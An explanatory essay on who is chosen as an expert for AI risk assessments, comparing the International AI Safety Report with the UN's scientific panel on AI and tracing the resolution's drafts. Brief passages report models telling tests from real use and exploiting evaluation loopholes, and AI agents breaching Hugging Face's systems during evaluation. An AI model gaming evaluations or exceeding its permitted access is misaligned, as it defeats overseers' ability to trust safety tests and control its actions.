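# Who counts as an expert in scientific panels on AI risk

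## The panels and how their members are chosen

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts weigh the existing research on a subject for policymakers. They don't do new research for the report or recommend policies. The usual model is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988.

Two international bodies now do this for artificial intelligence. One produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the British government commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as large language models. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed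 in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the panel.

People have long disagreed about who belongs on these panels. They dispute how to balance machine learning researchers with experts from other disciplines, and whether governments should help choose the scientists. They also disagree about whether AI company staff should serve, and how many seats should go to the Global South (developing countries as a group).

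Membership matters because an assessment is mostly judgement. The authors decide which studies are good enough to cite, how to word a finding when the studies conflict, and which risks get a chapter. They have more to decide in AI than in many fields because much of the relevant work never goes through peer review. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the Safety Report's first principles and procedures, allowed unreviewed sources if they were of high quality, so the authors have to judge quality themselves. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) pointed out, however, that an emphasis on peer-reviewed research shuts out the most current information, which AI companies hold as proprietary.

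No one certifies experts on AI risk. The field has no standard degree and no professional body with a register, so a government cannot ask for a degree and a licence as it would with a structural engineer or a physician. No single discipline covers the field either. Judging whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen requires knowledge of both machine learning and biology, while the model's effect on wages is a question for economists. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* for its Panel invited people from core AI (robotics, language, safety and alignment, links to neuroscience), applied AI (climate, agriculture, drug discovery, online harms) and "related fields" such as ethics, international law, standards and foresight. It did not specify a degree. The European Commission set stricter requirements for a separate panel of 60 that will alert its AI Office to emerging risks.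 Members must have a PhD or equivalent experience and be independent of every AI provider.

### From an "IPCC for AI" to the UN Panel

The idea of an "IPCC for AI" dates from 2018, when the governments of France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI. The proposal led in 2020 to the Global Partnership on AI, whose expert groups ran projects on particular topics but did not regularly assess the whole literature.

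In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group whose members served in a personal capacity. In November governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit and commissioned the Safety Report. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

The UN moved more slowly, because it wanted every member state to agree. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance in September 2024. That same month, member states committed to creating both when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Settling the terms took another eleven months, until member states adopted General Assembly resolution 79/325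 by consensus on 26 August 2025. During the negotiations, the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that usually speaks together with China, wanted a larger role for governments than richer countries would accept.

By the time the UN Panel existed, the Safety Report had narrowed its scope. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second full edition to "emerging risks", their term for risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had covered, and named the UN Panel among the assessments that would consider such broader concerns.

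### Who writes the Safety Report and who only comments

The 2024 rules give the Chair final authority over the report's scope, who writes it, and its content, down to the wording. According to the UK government (2025), Britain, as host of the summit, commissioned Bengio as Chair. Participating countries did not elect him.

| Layer | Who chooses its members | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The UK government, as summit host | Has the last word on scope, writers and text |
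| Lead writers, chapter leads, writing group | The Chair, with advice from the secretariat | Draft the report |
| Senior advisers | The Chair | Advise the writers and comment on drafts |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD, one nominee each | Comment on drafts; may ask for a dissent on the record |
| Outside reviewers | The 2024 rules make no provision for them | Comment on drafts |

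The drafting team for the 2026 edition had 33 members besides Bengio. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria. Three chapter leads, four "core writers" and a writing group of 24 worked under them. Under the rules, the Chair is to draw on a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise, but there is no quota for country, gender or discipline. The same rules apply to the senior advisers, who numbered 24 in 2026 and included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

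Governments take part in the *International AI Safety Report* through its Expert Advisory Panel, where "expert" means whomever a government decides to nominate. Some members are scientists. On the UK government's membership list of July 2025, Brazil, China and India each had a professor. France had its national coordinator for AI, Türkiye had the director general who handles EU and foreign relations at its industry ministry, and Japan had the chief technology officer of Sony Group. The United States had a Commerce Department lawyer on that list, but by February 2026 it no longer appeared among the 29 nominating countries.

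These nominees have limited control over the text. They meet at least twice while a report is being prepared. Bengio chairs the meetings, and he and the secretariat try to bring the nominees to a consensus. If they can't agree, he decides. A member who still disagrees with the near-final draft can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Bengio and colleagues describe the Advisory Panel's contribution in 2026 as "technical feedback only".

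These procedures formally applied only to the first report (the interim version and the January 2025 edition), and the UK government promised to review them before any later one. Bengio and colleagues describe a 2026 process that closely fits the older rules, with a difference of emphasis. In their account, the writing team jointly has full discretion over the content, under the Chair's leadership, while the Chair keeps "ultimate responsibility". Neither document specifies what would happen if Bengio and his lead writers disagreed.

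The outside reviewers are the broadest group. Specialists review early drafts of the parts they know about. A consolidated draft then goes to the Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations, and to 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers act on comments where they think it appropriate.

The secretariat has a less visible influence, because it manages recruitment and advises the Chair on whom to include in the writing group. The UK AI Security Institute shares that work with Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Britain has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international host for it.

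### How the UN filled its 40 seats

The UN General Assembly established the UN Panel through resolution 79/325, formally titled *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution calls for one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with thematic briefs where the members think them necessary. The Panel's scope excludes military uses. Its report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. This makes the Panel what the United Nations University (2025) calls a science-policy interface, an institution that interprets a body of evidence for policymakers and leaves the policy to them.

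Selection began with an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates filled in an online form and emailed a CV in English of no more than three pages. The post is unpaid. The UN took applications directly from individuals, but at least one country seems to have screened applicants itself first. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications*, addressed to researchers in Algeria, listed a "national validation step" with a deadline of 20 October, before the submission to the UN.

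More than 2,600 applications arrived from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three parts of the UN system reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies; UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture; and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel describes two stages. Reviewers first assessed every candidate for outstanding expertise. The choice of 40 then also took account of disciplinary range, geography, gender and nominations from member states. Neither text gives the weights, the scores or the length of any shortlist, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the choice was made at each stage.

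Guterres told reporters on 4 February 2026 that he had sent the names of his 40 nominees to the General Assembly, as Arab News reported in *UN chief nominates 40 experts to serve on first global, independent scientific panel on AI*. The Assembly then voted to appoint them. Leila Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, says their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

The members elected two co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March. The resolution required one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa's election shows how broadly "AI and related fields" can be interpreted.

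From that point governments have had little direct say over what the Panel writes. Its members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and have to listen to its views. But the Panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary, in which all member states set the rules and approve the products, or of its summary for policymakers, the short version of a report that governments approve line by line. UN staff have no power of approval over the findings either.

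The resolution set no other rules to replace the plenary. Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to negotiate on AI for the Group of 77, made this point a month before the Panel reported. He wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the Panel to devise its procedures from scratch. The Panel had little time to do so. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) drafted its preliminary report in about three months, over more than 60 virtual meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and published it on 1 July. It described the contents as a "broad consensus" and said that no member had to endorse every point.

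Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, one of whom had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, criticized that formula. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objected that the Panel had not explained how it reaches a conclusion when its members disagree. Bengio settles disagreements on the Safety Report, at least under the 2024 rules, but the resolution gives him no such power as co-chair of the UN Panel.

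In both bodies, then, the choice of members serves much of the purpose that government approval serves in the IPCC, and some of the same people have roles in both. Besides Bengio, the UN Panel includes Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, two senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel in 2025. The UN's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel that year was Amandeep Gill, who heads the digital office that helped review the applications and who now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

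### Criteria that pull against each other

Two paragraphs of the resolution govern who may sit on the UN Panel. Paragraph 2 covers conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or personal ties that could bias an expert's judgement or reasonably appear to. Candidates must disclose all such ties with their nomination and keep the disclosure current if they join the Panel. Candidates must also commit to a substantial share of the meetings, drafting and reviewing.

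Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General is to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. He must take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.

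The UN General Assembly did not rank these criteria, and they do not all favour the same people. Expertise and geography conflict most clearly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and that the expertise to evaluate such models is concentrated where AI is built. If expertise meant only close knowledge of those systems, a list of the best 40 people would probably lean heavily on those two countries. The cap allows them four of the 40 seats between them, and Guterres used all four. Germany is the only other country with two members, so the Panel lists 37 nationalities for its 40 members.

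How much expertise a panel loses this way depends on what counts as expertise. The preliminary report cites a study in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Someone who has worked with patients in that language may see the danger before a model's developers do. If that knowledge counts as expertise, geographical balance adds expertise that a ranking by machine learning credentials would miss. But the cap is an imprecise way to get it, because it is based on nationality and affiliation and ignores the country where a person works. Anyone counting seats for the Global South therefore has to specify whether they are counting by nationality or by country of work.

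There is a similar tension between expertise and independence. Some important knowledge about the newest models exists only inside the companies that make them, and the people who have it receive salaries or grants from those companies. The European Commission resolved this by excluding people with such ties. The General Assembly asked candidates only to disclose conflicts of interest, and its text leaves open whether someone with a serious conflict should be passed over or appointed but recused from certain chapters. Tucker and colleagues noted that the preliminary report came without declarations of individual members' interests.

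Independence from governments is also a matter of degree. Members serve in their personal capacity, but a nomination from their government counts for something in their selection. The diplomatic phrase "due consideration" commits the Secretary-General to very little, so others can't tell how much weight he gave to a state's backing.

Another difficulty is that some criteria apply to each person and others to the group. Reviewers can judge expertise one candidate at a time, but balance depends on the whole panel, so whether a candidate should get the last of the 40 seats depends on who holds the other 39. Under the resolution, "an interdisciplinary perspective" could mean 40 people who each work across fields or 40 specialists from different fields.

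The conflict between expertise and balance may have been milder in practice than in principle. There were about 65 applications for every seat, so Guterres could probably require a high level of expertise and still balance regions and sexes (the Panel has 19 women and 21 men). This applies to expertise as the open call broadly defined it. In a narrow field, such as safety testing of the most advanced models, the pool would have been much smaller and the cap on nationalities more of a constraint.

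The workload also affects who can serve, although the criteria don't mention it. Sixty meetings in three months is a lot to ask of unpaid members, and it is easiest for those with a secure post and an employer willing to release them. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries but makes no provision for members' time. The Assembly can revisit these terms in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue.

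## The view that scientists should be chosen for technical standing and left to write

One way to resolve the conflict between these criteria is to put technical standing first, keep the panel small enough to work quickly, and give governments no say over the text. The Safety Report comes closest to this in practice, since its Chair picks the writers and they have full discretion over the content. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also claims "full discretion" over what it publishes, but Guterres had to weigh region, gender and government nominations when he chose its members.

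This view combines two claims that can be held separately, that scientists should be chosen for their technical standing and that they should control what the report says. Most of the arguments for the view support the second claim.

### Speed, technical evidence and credibility

AI changes faster than governments negotiate. According to Bengio and colleagues, in the year between the Safety Report's two full editions, AI agents went from reliably finishing coding tasks that take a human programmer under ten minutes to reliably finishing some that take about half an hour. The IPCC typically takes five to seven years over an assessment, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues noted in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), so an AI assessment on that timetable would describe systems that companies had long since replaced. The Safety Report came out in an interim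 version and two full editions within 27 months of the Bletchley summit.

Even annual reports may be too slow. In June 2026 the European Union told the UN Panel's co-chairs that capabilities were evolving faster than annual reports and asked what they would publish in between (*EU Statement*, 2026). Shorter papers now supplement both the Panel's reports and the Safety Report. The UK government issued the Safety Report's second "Key Update", on risk management, in November 2025. The UN Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about AI agents that had breached Hugging Face's systems that summer while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an advance unedited version. If the Panel had needed every member state's consent, the United States could have delayed the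 brief. OpenAI is an American company, and the US had voted in February against appointing the Panel's members.

Working faster leaves less time for review, though. Oweke points out that the long cycles of the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity allow extensive review of drafts, and that the UN Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

Much of the evidence also takes technical skill to judge. In public health, researchers score observational data under a standard system called GRADE to determine whether policymakers should use it. AI has no equivalent. The Safety Report's writers judge for themselves whether a source is original, influential and open about its methods and limitations, as Bommasani explained in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). (Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, is one of those writers. NeurIPS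 is the leading academic conference on AI.)

Safety tests show why technical standing matters. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good score may therefore mean that a model is safe, or only that it recognised the test. Someone who builds such tests knows to check for this, while a diplomat probably doesn't. This is a strong reason to include test builders on a panel but a weaker reason to include only them, because being able to interpret an evaluation doesn't make someone a good judge of wages or pathogens, or even a good forecaster of AI, a skill researchers have studied separately.

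Governments have argued that the UN Panel's credibility depends on its scientific independence and rigour. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026, the delegate of Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia and South Korea. She called on the members to uphold the Panel's "scientific excellence and independence", which she described as essential to its legitimacy, as UNRIC reported in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The British delegate said that the Panel's reports would be widely used only if people trusted its independence and rigour. He wanted the members to write their own procedures, and urged them to "agree between themselves" how to write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those rules.

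Support for this view extends beyond rich countries. India's ambassador told the co-chairs that the Panel should avoid becoming "a forum for political negotiation" (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*). He also asked for equal attention to AI's benefits and for strict adherence to the mandate that states had agreed, so the independence India supports is within limits set by governments.

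If governments can edit a finding, readers can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a delegate's objection. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". Bommasani is more sympathetic to the IPCC. Its scientists can veto any edit that misrepresents the scientific consensus, and once governments have endorsed a summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations. Government editing may make a report somewhat less credible, but it also commits governments to the result. None of these authors measured whether readers trust an independent text more, so the argument from credibility has less support than the argument from speed.

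Excluding governments doesn't remove the pressure to compromise either. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She described the coming report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and said the differences between nations had not been the hardest part. The Safety Report can avoid this pressure because the 2024 rules let Bengio settle a disagreement himself, but its credibility then depends heavily on one person's judgement.

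### A fast body and a slow one

The best-developed version of the view, in an August 2024 paper by Pouget and colleagues, applies it to only half the work of assessing AI risk. It draws on a private workshop on the future of these assessments that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. The paper's 24 authors did not all agree with every point.

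Robert Trager, an Oxford political scientist who was one of the 24 and helped convene the workshop, had earlier worked on a different idea with Bengio and other co-authors. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a single intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks. They foresaw that the commission would have little research on advanced AI to assess and would have to fight the politicisation of its work.

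Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could meet all the demands on it. They argued that a narrow report on the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries, such as China and France, that worry more about missing the economic benefits, while a broad report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about.

Rigour also conflicts with political buy-in. To keep up with research that appears outside peer review, an assessment needs a sizable group of highly competent scientists who can act on their own judgement. Policymakers accept findings more readily when they have helped draft them, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken it. The authors thought this danger was greatest where the evidence is most uncertain, such as when a panel assigns likelihoods to future scenarios.

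They proposed two reports. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which scientists and governments would work together over several years to produce a report on a wide range of risks and benefits. A separate organisation would continue the British-led work, reporting at least once a year on only the risks of advanced AI. An international group of independent academics would have editorial control of this second report, and governments' role might be limited to endorsing the questions. The UN could formally request the annual report as an input to its own. The two bodies could share experts and staff, but neither should have to wait for the other.

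The authors didn't think a report needed governments as co-writers to have influence. They cited the 2006 Stern Review, an analysis of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and the UN then drew on. At least two authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, have also written for the Safety Report, so the group had some stake in its recommendation that the work continue.

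The Safety Report has mostly developed as this advice recommended. It remains annual and scientist-led, has had a narrower scope since 2026, and shares several people with the UN Panel. Two recommendations have not yet been carried out. Pouget and colleagues wanted a permanent host, and considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, but Britain still runs the secretariat with Mila. They also wanted more countries involved, but the number with nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel fell from 30 in 2024 to 29 in 2026.

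The UN did nearly the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues advised. It created a panel that reports every year and whose text governments cannot change. Pouget and colleagues had considered a similar model, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, but expected it to work less well for AI because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economics. Governments supply that committee with data, commission its reports and comment on drafts, but don't approve them. They have an even smaller role in the UN's AI panel.

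The Panel owes some of its freedom to a deadlock between governments. Developing countries asked for what Oweke calls a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel guidance, and the Global North fervently opposed any such channel.

Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to win political legitimacy. The first part of that warning looks wrong so far. Tucker and colleagues complained that the preliminary report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence, and the Panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. The second part is harder to dismiss. The two reports were supposed to make up for each other's weaknesses, but scientists now control both, and governments help draft neither. The American vote against the appointments shows how much political support is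 missing, although a bigger role for governments might not have won that vote, since the US delegate complained that the UN should not be dealing with AI at all.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a middle course in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Between 15 and 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft the annual report, and a council of 40 states would then vote on it. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, voted for an amendment. Any single state could add a dissenting footnote. This would have avoided the IPCC's need for consensus while giving governments a reason to read the drafts. But approving the whole report would also have needed a two-thirds vote, so 14 states acting together could have blocked it, a weakness the proposal doesn't discuss. The General Assembly instead chose a single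 panel of 40 individuals, with no council of states above it.

### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani would go further and leave the matter to the research community. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about it. Researchers already produce plenty of evidence (NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025), and he considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available. But he found no established process for forming a consensus, in which experts argue until they generally agree on what the evidence supports. He wrote before the UN Panel existed, and added in a footnote that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardise its role.

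He rejects the AI summits as a venue because politics drives them. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris told the summit in Britain that the US wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Two years later in Paris, her successor J.D. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. NeurIPS, by contrast, has the standing to bring AI scientists together and speak for them.

Under this modest proposal, NeurIPS could try out a standing working group, a special track for papers that build consensus, and debates with surveys of attendees before and after. Bommasani suggests starting with two questions whose answers regulators already depend on: which tests of AI models are valid enough to use in law, and how to set the threshold above which a model falls under a rule. The Biden administration based its threshold on computing power, requiring developers to report safety tests on any model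 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for risk.

Bommasani considers a consensus process legitimate if the participants are scientists and if scientists can easily take part. NeurIPS meets the second condition fairly well. Over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, although some researchers can't get visas and would have to take part online. The first condition decides who counts as an expert, which in effect means anyone in the community that attends NeurIPS, along with researchers who work specifically on AI policy. Bommasani describes this community as multidisciplinary, and names computer science, neuroscience, cognitive science and statistics. A labour economist or a human rights lawyer could attend, but the conference isn't mainly for people in their fields.

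Choosing scientists for their technical standing and leaving them to write seems right for a question such as whether a coding benchmark measures coding ability. It works less well for thresholds. A threshold based on computing power covers the largest models, while one based on the number of users covers the most widely used ones. The choice between them depends partly on which harms the threshold is meant to prevent. Machine learning researchers can say how accurately each quantity can be measured, but they have no special authority on which harms matter more.

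Bommasani anticipates two objections. Many researchers will say that policy is outside NeurIPS's remit. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and has widened its remit many times. Others will say that the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027 and others consider it an important but normal technology. He answers that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things. This is plausible, but it limits what the process could deliver. As he acknowledges, a search for consensus tends to play down extreme possibilities, and in AI experts disagree most about those.

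He is less convincing on industry. He concedes that AI companies have a large presence among NeurIPS attendees, a place in its leadership and a major role in its funding, and he believes the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. But the review rules cover individual reviewers and papers, and weren't designed for a field that depends on the industry as a whole.

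### Who decides what counts as merit

The main objection to this approach is that "merit" hides choices that somebody has made. Nearly everyone claims to want selection on merit. The Group of 77 sought a larger role for governments, yet its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) also called for "merit-based" selection. The word settles little until someone specifies what candidates should be good at and how to compare an outstanding economist with an outstanding computer scientist.

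The British government made the first of these choices for the Safety Report when it picked Bengio. Pouget and colleagues admired the report, but listed among its limitations that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally and given the Chair full editorial control, and that the few dozen countries involved were mostly rich. The UK government wrote in January 2025, however, that the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel had agreed the procedures. Both accounts may be true, if Britain drafted the rules and the others accepted them. Even so, Britain had picked the Chair, and the panel's members were nominees from countries it had invited to its summit. The report's wording is therefore independent of governments, but Britain made the choices that started the process.

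Defenders reasonably reply that someone has to choose first in any process, and that a vote of 193 states wouldn't make the choice neutral. Britain published its rules within three months of the summit, so everyone could see who held the power, and the participating countries later agreed that Britain should keep providing the secretariat. The rules also gave the governments' nominees the right to have their disagreements noted in the report. Ireland's representative used this right to add a brief dissent to the interim version.

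This right is worth having because it prevents the Chair from presenting agreement where there was none, and it takes almost no time. The UN Panel's preliminary report has nothing comparable, so a reader can't tell who disagreed or about what. The European Union had asked the co-chairs two weeks earlier how the report would reflect disagreements.

The right to dissent doesn't fully answer the objection, though. It applies only once the report is nearly final, after the Chair has settled the scope and the list of writers. It formally covered only the first report. It also belongs to the wrong people if the aim is to trust scientists over governments. A government's nominee can ask for a footnote, but the UK government's rules give no such right to a scientist in the writing group whom the Chair overrules. That scientist has only the general disclaimer that the report doesn't necessarily represent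 the views of any individual contributor.

The objection is therefore right that technical merit can't select a panel by itself, but it gives much less reason to restrict what the members write once they are chosen. Guterres didn't choose the UN Panel's members on technical standing alone, and they have had at least as much freedom over their text as the writers Bengio picked.

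## The view that governments and regions should choose the experts

Governments have a strong claim to choose the experts because they are the intended readers of an assessment and only they can turn its findings into law. The Group of 77 pressed this claim in 2025, when UN member states negotiated the terms of the UN Panel. It wanted governments to elect the Panel's leaders and every region to have a fair share of the seats. It got much of what it wanted on regional balance but little on government control.

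### Why governments want a say

The main argument is that governments act on findings they helped to commission. Oweke writes that governments grant political legitimacy to institutions they see as responsive to their priorities, representative of different national circumstances and aware of the politics of policymaking. A panel cut off from governments may produce good science that no ministry uses. Ministers can't easily dismiss a panel's answers as someone else's opinion if their own government helped to frame the questions and nominate the authors.

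Morse and colleagues, who wanted a council of 40 states to vote on the Panel's reports, also wanted that council to approve the experts. UN officials would process the applications and propose a slate. They cited two precedents. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, a council of 36 states appoints the expert commission on air navigation. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, a board of 35 states approves changes to safety standards. These are good precedents for letting states appoint technical experts, but weaker evidence that governments would heed an assessment of AI. Both agencies produce standards that states have practical reasons to follow, while a government can ignore an assessment with few consequences.

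Developing countries also worry that experts picked by a few rich countries will reflect those countries' concerns. This can happen without bad faith, because experts tend to know best the research and problems closest to them. When the General Assembly questioned the UN Panel's co-chairs in June 2026, Indonesia said there was still little research on AI from developing countries. Uganda said such countries lacked the scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. Morocco asked the Panel to explain what AI does for development as well as its risks, according to UN Transcripts. A group that Britain had assembled after an AI safety summit might not have started from those concerns.

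This worry supports giving every region seats, but a UN official can do that without asking any government whom to pick. Only the argument about commissioning supports letting governments choose the experts. Supporters of state involvement can reply that an outsider who fills Africa's seats may favour Africans who trained abroad and share the outsider's outlook. Ressa told the Assembly that many of the Panel's members were "hybrid" like her, living in one country but moving between several. A government presumably knows better than UN staff in New York or Geneva which of its scientists work on the country's own problems.

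### What the Group of 77 proposed

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiations. In February 2025 they circulated a summary of what delegations had told them. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) described a panel of independent experts chosen for scientific merit through open nominations. A selection committee would oversee the process, but the paper left open who would sit on it.

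Iraq's delegation replied on 14 March on behalf of the Group of 77 (G77), which "strongly" rejected the selection committee and proposed a structure with three layers instead. Government representatives would form a plenary. Member states would nominate and elect the members of a bureau, a small group that leads the work. Independent scientists, selected on merit, would staff the working groups. The IPCC is organised in broadly this way. The G77 argued that only a structure with several layers could balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility".

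The proposal left the science to scientists, and the statement didn't ask for governments to approve reports line by line. But it didn't specify who would judge the scientists' merit. If the bureau had done so, as it does at the IPCC, governments would have elected the people who picked the authors.

The bloc also wanted geographical balance to have priority at every level, and fellowships or training programmes to prepare more experts from the Global South. It asked for annual reports, quarterly digests and occasional special reports. Governments would have struggled to keep to that schedule if their plenary had insisted on discussing each publication, and the statement did not address this.

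### Six versions of the selection clause

The first full text of the resolution, called the "zero draft", came out five days later. The International Chamber of Commerce reproduced it clause by clause with comments (ICC, 2025). *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, lists the dates of the later versions. The drafts don't record which delegation asked for each change, but comparing them shows who stood to gain.

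| Version (2025) | How members would be selected | Who gained influence over appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints an Expert Committee of 20. The General Assembly elects an Advisory Committee of 40, with equal shares for the regional groups. | The Secretary-General, who fills the committee that runs the work. Regions get guaranteed seats on the weaker one. |
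| First revision, 15 May | An appointment committee of 20 selects all 40 members. A new Plenary on AI elects half of the committee and the Secretary-General names the other half. | Governments, which get a share in selecting every member. |
| Second revision, 4 June | After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40 and the Assembly appoints them. He gives due consideration to nominations from states and others. | The Secretary-General, who alone draws up the list. Governments keep the final vote. |
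| Third revision, 24 June | The list is no longer "closed". No more than two members may share a nationality, and UN employees may not serve. | Countries with few AI researchers, at the expense of those with many. |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The reference to nominations disappears. A cap on members from one affiliation replaces the cap on nationality. | The Secretary-General, and countries with many AI researchers. |
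| Final text, 26 August | Due consideration returns, for nominations from states only. Both caps apply. | Governments, over other nominators, and countries with few AI researchers. |

The zero draft gave each side a committee, but the Expert Committee would have had more power. It would define the research areas, appoint the chairs of the working groups and oversee everything the Panel produced, while the Advisory Committee would "contribute". Each of the UN's five regional groups would have had eight seats on the Advisory Committee, so Africa's 54 states would have had as many as Eastern Europe's 23. The ICC welcomed the Expert Committee as small and agile. It wanted the process for electing the Advisory Committee explained, and asked for open applications.

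The first revision came closest to what the Group of 77 had requested. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a Plenary on AI that would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. The revision kept an appointment committee, which the Group of 77 had said was unnecessary, but changed it so that governments would elect ten of its 20 members. The Secretary-General would have chosen the other ten, so neither group of members could have outvoted the other.

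Three weeks later, the second revision removed both the Plenary and the committee. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), an appeal from a digital rights organisation, called this revision "a clear regression". It objected that the new appointment process was "more state-centric" and asked for stakeholders outside government to have a broader role in selection. The objection is only half right, because although the Assembly would now appoint the members, states would lose their half of the appointment committee. Outsiders lost an independent committee, but most of its power went to the Secretary-General, who would draw up the list after considering nominations from anyone.

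Global Partners Digital also reported that the Group of 77 and China, which includes most of the world's governments, could not support the second revision of the draft. The bloc wanted arrangements that put member states first and gave priority to helping developing countries shape their own AI policies. A civil society group thought the revision already gave governments too large a role.

Negotiations over the last three versions dealt with smaller points. The third revision deleted the word "closed", which had most clearly limited the UN General Assembly to accepting or rejecting all 40 names together, although the Assembly did eventually vote on them together. The fourth revision dropped nominations altogether. For developing countries, it added an instruction to consider candidates from places at varying levels of technological development.

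The final resolution again mentions nominations from member states, but no others. The UN General Assembly's third revision had also required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to "other nominations", which would have included those from a university or a scientific academy. According to Oweke, the bloc of developing countries had argued for greater government involvement in nominating experts, so the change was probably a concession to it. The concession was small, because a nomination gives a candidate no right to a seat and people without one could still apply.

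### What the negotiators left open

Oweke's analysis is mostly about what the final text left out. He negotiated for the side that lost the argument over government control, but he accepts much of the other side's case. He writes that too much government involvement can compromise scientific credibility, and that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. He is more concerned that governments removed the plenary without replacing it.

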